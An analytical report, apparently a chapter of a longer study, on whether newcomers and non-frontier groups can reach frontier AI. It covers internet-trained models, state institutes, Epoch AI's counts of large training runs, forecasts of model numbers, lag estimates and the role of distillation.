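Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest model yet trained this way, according to its developers. The company Covenant AI pretrained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. This table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in data centres. MMLU tests general knowledge with four possible answers per question, so guessing scores about 25. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

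| Model | Trained | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | over the internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | over the internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| K2 (LLM360) | in a data centre | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
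| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | in a data centre | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B was a large improvement on earlier training runs over the internet, since Consilience, still unfinished when tested, did no better than guessing. It also matched Llama 2 with little more than half the compute, which is respectable, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and Covenant AI could use better training text than Meta had then. A late training stage on higher-quality data probably helped a good deal. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the paper on SparseLoCo, gives the model an MMLU score of only 61.1, apparently from before that stage.

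Lidin and colleagues report that the participants computed for 20 minutes in each round and then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, with no participant downloading faster than 500 megabits a second or uploading faster than 110. These numbers are hard to reconcile. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the updates from 19 other participants at 500 megabits a second takes about ten minutes. The participants may have had faster connections than stated, in which case the run shows less about ordinary internet links than it seems to.

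The arrangement resembles a market for spare accelerators more than a club of hobbyists. Each participant had to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a blockchain network rewarded participants for useful work.

Covenant-72B used about 1/740 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 3, which was already a year old. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3 is a more encouraging comparison for these groups, because it came close to the frontier with only seven times Covenant-72B's compute.

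The gap in compute between training over the internet and frontier training has been closing. Epoch estimates that the compute used for internet training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. The two would meet in five or six years if both trends held, but Epoch doubts that they will, because someone would have to supply the chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not a leading model today. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch does not expect either the current trend or investment on that scale to bring internet training to the frontier this decade.

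### From volunteers to services and donors

Prime Intellect has tried reinforcement learning, a part of training better suited to the internet. Most of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do alone as long as it has a fairly recent copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way across an open network. More than 800 machines contributed, but the training started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba, which had already done the expensive pretraining in a data centre.

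Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3. By October 2026 it was selling training, computing time and access to models. In *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), its engineers explain how more than 2,000 copies of its coding agent, running on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rewrote the agent's own software. Prime Intellect had become a useful supplier to other developers, but it relied on another company's model for demanding work.

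Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, depends on a large donor. Its ten engineers, up from one a year earlier, now work for the non-profit Open Athena, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). In August 2026 they started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The computing power came from a gift by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which gave 1 December as the planned end of pretraining.

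Anyone can watch the run live, and the team published a prediction of the model's final score based on runs 300 times smaller. The planned compute is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Covenant-72B's and three-quarters of DeepSeek-V3's. That would have been nearly enough for a frontier model in late 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used more than 25 times as much.

### Falcon and Wu Dao

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, came closer to the frontier than any of the collectives. It released Falcon-40B in May 2023 and Falcon-180B that September. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the larger model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, using up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The institute could train the model without owning a cluster because it could afford to rent one.

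The rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon-180B. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later and almost a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Falcon's developers ranked it among the world's top three language models, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. This ranking was generous, since it left out Anthropic's Claude 2 and their own results put Falcon slightly behind PaLM-2-Large. But they had good reason to rank it above Llama 2, so it was arguably the best open-weight model of the time.

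The institute then moved to smaller models. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters. Small models are cheaper to run and suit many users, but they do not compete with the leading models. By the time Falcon 3 came out, governments had begun to treat the institute as a frontier developer, and it had signed the voluntary safety commitments announced in Seoul in May 2024.

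The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, drew even more attention in June 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and worked with both text and images. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, so its total size is a poor guide to its training compute or quality. The academy announced record scores on several benchmarks. No independent test seems to have ranked Wu Dao 2.0 against GPT-3, so the common claim that China had overtaken OpenAI was based mostly on the model's size.

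### Abu Dhabi's K2 models

A second Abu Dhabi institution has remained active for longer. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) took part in LLM360, the project behind the 65-billion-parameter K2 of 2024, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025 MBZUAI and the Emirati technology group G42 (2025) announced K2 Think, a reasoning model that they said outperformed models 20 times its size. It was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so Alibaba had done the pretraining.

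The university then trained a base model of its own, with about 70 billion parameters. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that it beat Qwen2.5-72B, then fifteen months old, and approached the larger Qwen3-235B. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the reasoning version the university's first "fully sovereign" one.

K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is the highest-ranking recent model from a state institution outside China. The largest of its six versions has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. These are some of the scores that the university's Institute of Foundation Models gives in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*:

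| Test | K2 Horizon | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 34.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs on a command line) | 70.2 | 53.9 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert knowledge) | 32.0 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research problems in physics) | 8.6 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon matched or beat Nvidia's model, which was three months older, on every test the institute reported for both. That is a notable result for a university, given how many chips Nvidia could have used. But K2 Horizon trailed GLM-5.2 on most of the tests, and the institute did not include stronger models such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison.

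In independent rankings, K2 Horizon was good but not among the leaders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index at release, 30 points above its predecessor. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In August, Willison (2026) noted a score of 52 for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, one-fourteenth as many as K2 Horizon.

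Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder. The unchanged K2 Horizon scored 31 in October, according to the firm's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, but only 18 by late November. On the November scale, K2 Horizon tied for tenth among the 12 open-weight models listed in the firm's *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was first with 46. The best closed models scored 60 or more, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

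MBZUAI (2026) also promoted K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history, with training data and code as well as weights. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) pointed out the next day that the data was missing. The model's download page still listed the data, the training code and the intermediate copies of the model as coming later, so until they are released, K2 Horizon is an open-weight model like many others.

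### Apertus and public supercomputers

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, present it as a model that complies with the law and serves many languages. The team trained it on text in more than 1,800 languages and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the pages were collected.

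The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's compute, yet Apertus was never close to V3 in general ability. It is a dense model, and its developers devoted much of the training to languages that standard tests barely cover. They also left out data that companies use. Apertus may well have achieved its purpose, but its developers were not trying to build the most capable model possible.

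Public machines can now handle larger models than this. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model of about a trillion parameters on shared European computers. Engineers had considered such a run unfeasible because the connections between chips on these machines are a bottleneck. The run is evidence of what the computers and software can do, but a model of that size can still be mediocre.

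### Why most of them fell back

This table gives each model's position when it came out and about a year afterwards. Compute figures again come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | At release | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 1.4 × 10²² | Among the best open models | Behind GPT-NeoX-20B |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Unknown | More parameters than any other language model | No independent ranking |
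| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 5.7 × 10²² | Largest dense open model | Behind Meta's LLaMA |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Comparable to GPT-3 in size, weaker in English | Behind Llama 2, which was less than half as large |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Arguably the best open model, behind GPT-4 | Behind Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6.0 × 10²² | Level with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Far behind; its successor used central training |
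| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Strong among fully open models | Behind newer open models, including K2 Horizon |

Rising costs explain part of this. If the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a grant that pays for a frontier run today will pay for a fifth of one next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. Cheaper chips slow the decline but do not stop it. A company whose model sells can raise more money for the next one, whereas BigScience would have needed a new and much larger allocation from the French state.

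Staff also left. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, started the company Conjecture in 2022, and several of Falcon's engineers founded Adaptive ML in Paris the next year. Established laboratories lose people too, but they can hire replacements at salaries that a volunteer group or a university cannot match. EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in 2023 and turned mainly to studying how models work.

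Neither reason explains the whole pattern, because Falcon-180B and Apertus each used more compute than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had spent a year and a half on model design before V3 and carried on afterwards, with the same team and backer, while most of the groups in the table made one large attempt. MBZUAI's record supports continuity as an explanation, since its funding continued and each of its models was much better than the last. MBZUAI has still not reached the frontier, so steady funding is evidently not enough either.

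To outsiders, many of these projects looked as promising as DeepSeek did in 2023. The Falcon team in Abu Dhabi had thousands of rented accelerators, a published method and a model near the top of the open rankings, which was more than High-Flyer could show at the time. Anyone predicting the next frontier developer from those signs would probably have chosen the Falcon team.

### What they left to others

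These groups made it cheaper for others to train models, even when the groups' own models were soon out of date. Nvidia and Microsoft took much of the training text for Megatron-Turing NLG from the Pile. EleutherAI's testing software, listed in *EleutherAI* (2022), became a common standard, and Covenant AI used it four years later to compare its model with Llama 2. The Falcon team released 600 billion tokens of its filtered web text, about a sixth of what Falcon-180B trained on.

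People also carried knowledge from one project to another. Quentin Anthony helped write the papers on both GPT-NeoX-20B and Covenant-72B. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led Wu Dao, co-founded Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot. In November 2026, two of the four highest-scoring open-weight models were from their companies. Both men were accomplished researchers before Wu Dao and might have founded the same companies without it, but the project gave them early practice with very large models at public expense.

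## Counts: how many developers have trained models at each scale

Counting every known model above a certain size, and identifying who trained each one, helps show how common newcomers are. Case histories are less suited to this because they over-represent companies that make good stories.

### Epoch AI's search

Epoch AI's mid-2025 search provides such a count for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It started with seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. To find others, Epoch searched leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all above the threshold. On Chinese leaderboards it set a lower bar, using models trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP. It also checked the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face.

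Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known. It read off the compute that matched the score of the model in question, and used the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method tends to greatly overestimate training compute when a developer gets good scores from little compute.

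Besides the 33 models it counted, Epoch listed 22 that were probably below the threshold. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Nvidia and Huawei had published enough detail for a direct calculation, so their models are more certain to belong in the count than many leading models are.

### Who trained the 33 models

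Sorting Epoch's 33 models by the origin of their developers gives this result:

| Origin of developer | Developers (number of models) | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2) | 21 |
| Start-ups founded only to do AI | Inflection (2), Mistral (2), Z.ai (2) | 6 |
| Newcomers from other industries | Nvidia (1), Huawei (1), Aramco (1) | 3 |
| Disputed | xAI (2), ByteDance (1) | 3 |

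Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco were clearly newcomers from other industries, making up three of the 12 developers. Adding xAI and ByteDance, which had employed AI researchers for years, raises the count to five. Newcomers' share of the models was smaller, between 9% and 18%, because those first three had each trained only one model of this size while the incumbents kept training more. Aramco's Metabrain is the least certain of the three models, and without it, clear newcomers would be two of 11 developers.

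Epoch's starting list of companies with enough hardware included only half of the 12 developers. It left out Huawei, Aramco, all three AI start-ups, and Anthropic, which may have been left out because it rented its chips. Epoch found these six in other ways, but someone who watched only the owners of large clusters would have missed the start-ups at least as often as the newcomers from other industries.

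### Developers the search could not find

Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if there is reliable documentation that the model exists. An unknown developer therefore appears only after it releases or announces something, and a search of leaderboards will find it only if its model scores well. Metabrain has no public scores, and Epoch could count it only because Aramco had announced its size. If Aramco had trained the same model for its own staff without announcing it, the count would have been 32.

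DeepSeek, the newcomer that came closest to the leaders in early 2025, is missing from the 33 models for a different reason. It trained V3 with about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have included V3, but anyone using it to look for the next DeepSeek would have had hundreds of models to examine. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, fewer than half of them notable enough for Epoch's main dataset.

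Counting by compute also makes China appear to have few developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes "a rotating cast of dozens" in China against three leading American companies. Epoch's count includes only three Chinese developers, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai, with four models between them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which does not select models by compute, listed 30 Chinese models and 50 American ones, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026). "Dozens" is still a high estimate if it means developers close to the frontier, but the compute count clearly leaves out many capable Chinese companies.

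### What has changed since mid-2025

Epoch AI's published list still had 33 models in November 2026, but at least four later models belong on it: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. Epoch AI has separately estimated the compute of the first three, though it calls all three figures speculative. MAI-Base-2 used very roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These additions bring the total to 37 models from 14 developers. The only clear newcomers are still Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco, so their share of developers falls to 21%. If xAI, ByteDance and the two cloud providers also count as newcomers, the share rises to half. DeepSeek may also have crossed the threshold with V4, and Meituan with LongCat-2.0. If both did, five of 16 developers, or 31%, would be clear newcomers.

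Newcomers are much rarer among the largest training runs. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch has estimates for six models released in 2025 that used at least a tenth of that, and all six came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MAI-Base-2 is probably close to that level too. No newcomer outside the disputed group is known to have trained a model on this scale, so the others that came near the frontier used far less compute than the leaders.

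### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass various thresholds by the end of 2028. They project that the computing power used for AI will grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received roughly 90% of training compute.

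This table gives their 90% ranges. The last column gives the number of models with a known estimate, which is a minimum because many developers disclose nothing.

| Models counted | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 32–64 | 51–119 | 103–306 | 37 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 3–11 | 12–38 | 45–148 | 3 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run (new that year) | 7–25 | 6–29 | 7–35 | 6 in 2025 |

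The known counts look low, but they are a weak test of the forecast. More than a dozen models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released since August 2025, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have no compute figure in the dataset that Epoch AI published in May 2026. If each came from its own training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be about 50, near the bottom of the forecast's range for the end of 2026. The same companies also released more models later that year. However, some of these models probably share a base model, and those that do would together count only once.

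Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the last row is steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. If the largest run takes a share *s* of the year's training compute, and the rest is divided in the usual proportions, then:

number of models within a factor of ten ≈ ln 10 ÷ *s* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *s*

They let *s* vary between about 5% and 50%, with a typical value of 16%, which gives between 14 and 15 models. The count stays steady because they use the same range for every year, so it is not evidence that the number of leading models will stay the same. Past values of *s* range from 10% in 2024, which would give 23 models, to 46% in 2020, which would give 5.

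The forecast also assumes that more developers will join the leaders. To support this, Kumar and Manning cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers, but many of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft a year earlier. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within its ranges. This is weak support because they had built the method with data from those same years.

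In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It also projected that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would rise slowly to 11 a year in 2030. This implies about seven in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure. In both forecasts, the number of models above any fixed threshold rises quickly, which matters for laws that use one. But these are counts of models rather than developers, and a few incumbents that train several models each year could produce most of the increase without any newcomers.

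### Are newcomers more surprising than AI start-ups?

Start-ups founded only to do AI are a useful comparison, because they too had to catch up with the incumbents. If newcomers from other industries are especially hard to anticipate, they should surprise observers more often than these start-ups do.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how much a start-up can surprise observers. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 had "reset the AI race overnight", after American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

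There was good reason to expect a strong model from Moonshot, however. Eight months earlier, CAISI (2025) had found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

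How surprising K3 was also depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

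Observers had even longer to notice Z.ai. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces its GLM models back to March 2021, five years before GLM-5.2, and two of them were in Epoch's mid-2025 count. Reflection AI, an American start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was equally open about its aims when it raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models.

Newcomers and start-ups therefore seem to surprise people in different ways. Everyone knew that Moonshot was trying to build a model like K3, but people were surprised by how good it was. With newcomers from other industries, people are often surprised by who made the model. For example, many users credited Xiaomi's anonymous Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek. Investors had made a similar mistake in early 2025, when few had thought of DeepSeek as a competitor. These few cases do not show that newcomers from other industries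 cause surprise more often, especially since nobody seems to have recorded what observers expected of each developer beforehand.

### How far behind the best newcomers are

Surprise about a model's quality is easier to judge against a measured gap. The best measurement for a newcomer from another industry is still CAISI's May 2026 estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. For a model of ability *θ* and a task of difficulty *δ*, CAISI assumes that:

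probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models to compare their dates. On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's. If V4 solved half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of them.

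The trend lines matter because new leading models arrive only every few months. According to scaling01, the gap will look too long if it is measured from the last leading model that was worse than the follower, and too short if it is measured from the first that was better. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The gap could be reported as either eight months or five, and the uncertainty in Qwen's score is larger than the difference between its score and Gemini's.

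More recent measurements cover open-weight models in general. Epoch AI found that the best of them were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, or six months by a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average from 2023 to October 2025 had been three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months in visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyber skills in October. The cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, which is an AI start-up rather than a company from another industry.

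The best newcomers were probably about as far behind by then, since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was about level with GLM-5.3 in general ability, by Xiaomi's figures. Microsoft may be closer to the frontier, but the text-prediction score it published for MAI-Base-2 is hard to convert into a lag in months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would be only slightly more than the eight-month lag CAISI had already measured for V4.

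## Theory: why firms from nearby industries can enter

American television is one of the best-documented cases of newcomers from another industry. *Dominance by birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) uses data on all US radio manufacturers and every firm that entered television manufacturing to examine how a radio maker's experience related to whether it started making televisions, how long it lasted and how much it innovated. More experienced radio makers were more likely to enter, and those that did tended to survive longer and win larger market shares. Television became an oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers, and former radio makers dominated it.

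*The birth of capabilities* (Helfat and Lieberman, 2002) describes a similar pattern in other industries. A firm is more likely to enter an industry, survive and prosper the more closely its resources match what the industry needs. The resources it lacks affect whether it enters, how quickly, and how, for example by building a business or buying one.

For AI, this research predicts that chipmakers and cloud providers will enter early and do well, and that delivery and phone companies will enter later and buy or hire more of what they need. But the comparison with television has weaknesses. Radio makers could use their factories and dealers for televisions, while a trading firm has no existing outlets for a chatbot. Open-weight models are also easier to copy than televisions, because anyone can download one. A rival that took a television apart still needed a factory to copy it.

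Similarity is also hard to judge in advance. High-Flyer's industry was far from AI, but its computers and engineers were close to those used in AI. If observers decide which comparison matters only after a newcomer has succeeded, the theory can't predict outcomes because it would fit any of them. Klepper and Simons avoided a related problem by including radio makers that never tried television. Nobody seems to have made a similar list of the companies that owned thousands of accelerators in 2021, so it is unknown how much owning them raised the odds of entry.

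In some industries, many of the strongest entrants come from within. People who had left other car makers founded several leading American car companies. Likewise, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which needed no parent company in another industry.

### What a newcomer needs

A newcomer can own some of the inputs of a frontier model beforehand and has to buy, hire or copy the rest.

| Input | Who owned it beforehand | How others can get it | Main obstacle |
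|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | High-Flyer, Nvidia, Microsoft | Buy or rent them | Limited supply and export controls |
| Money | Meituan, Xiaomi, Aramco | Raise it from investors or a state | Investors may want quick returns |
| Skill in running clusters | High-Flyer, cloud providers | Hire engineers | Few people have run the largest clusters |
| Model designs | Few newcomers | Copy them from papers and code | Leading developers publish little |
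| Judgement about which experiments to run | Few newcomers | Hire researchers | It takes years to learn |
| Text for pretraining | X, in part | Download and filter it | Good filtering takes many trials |
| Examples for post-training | Companies with many users, in part | Buy them or generate them with another model | Expert work is expensive |

Money has become easier to raise. Venture capitalists hesitated over DeepSeek in 2023, but in May 2026 venture capitalists and other investors valued Moonshot at over $20 billion. Fortune reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was then just over $200 million, about a hundredth of that valuation. Having a rich parent company is therefore less of an advantage than it was, at least for a start-up that has already built a good model.

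The value of each input also depends on how easily a newcomer can get the others. When few people knew how to train a large model, a company with chips and money still had to recruit from that small group. Detailed papers from DeepSeek and others made the knowledge much easier to get, which helped companies whose main assets were chips and money. The papers were not enough for all of these companies, and Amazon still made slow progress.

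Data from a parent company may help too. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that China's independent laboratories copy from American models because they are short of good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use records from the rest of the business. This seems plausible for Alibaba or Tencent. It fits less well for DeepSeek, whose parent is a hedge fund, since a model learns little about language from stock prices. It also fits less well for Meituan, which trained LongCat for customer service on tasks the company had invented.

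### Recipes, weights and distillation

A published recipe spares a newcomer many failed experiments, the cost of which DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure for V3. DeepSeek had described a working method for balancing the load across a model's hundreds of experts, so Meituan did not have to discover one. Open weights save even more, because a developer can skip pretraining and start from a finished model, as MBZUAI did when it built K2 Think on Qwen. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But a developer that always starts from another company's model depends on that company to keep releasing new ones.

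In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns the probability that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *v* a probability *q*(*v*) and the student gives it *p*(*v*), training reduces this quantity, summed over all tokens in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

Companies that sell access to closed models do not usually reveal all those probabilities. The customer sees only the text, so the student learns from one token at each position:

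loss = −ln *p*(token the teacher wrote)

A student model can learn from a teacher model's probabilities for each word or only from the words the teacher produces. If the teacher was 60% sure of one word and 40% sure of another, the first method gives the student both numbers, while the second gives it a single word. Distillation from closed models uses the second method, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes it as training on synthetic data, which nearly every developer does.

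The compute savings reported for distillation can leave out the student model's pretraining. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 GPU-hours, against an estimated 1.2 million for training one from scratch. But at 40% of an H100's peak, 622 GPU-hours would be enough to train such a model on only about 19 billion tokens. That is far too little text to pretrain a good model, so the student must have been pretrained already. Distillation reduced the compute needed for the last stage of training, but someone else had already supplied the much larger amount needed for pretraining.

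### How much distillation contributed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It claims that such labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

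Those counts support the claim much better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, the only one of the three that came from another industry. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is a lot for post-training; Olmo 3's used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got at most 4 billion tokens, and Interconnects expected the effect on V4 to be negligible. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a good grader can help more than you would expect from the number of tokens.

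Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, and concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting capabilities this way (Toner 2026). The statements by OpenAI and Toner concern whether distillation happened, and it is much harder to establish how much it improved the models.

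The most detailed evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model further. In another, the university and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. The second project shows that researchers at Meituan, a delivery company, have used distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation explains LongCat's quality. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms,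 data and model design.

One technical reason to favour the second view is that reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts. Another model's answers can provide a good starting point, but they can't replace those attempts, which account for most of the computation. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, distillation should save a smaller share of the total cost.

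None of the three accused companies had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed reported the accusation. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion in 2025, when it told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web text used to train its base model might contain AI output.

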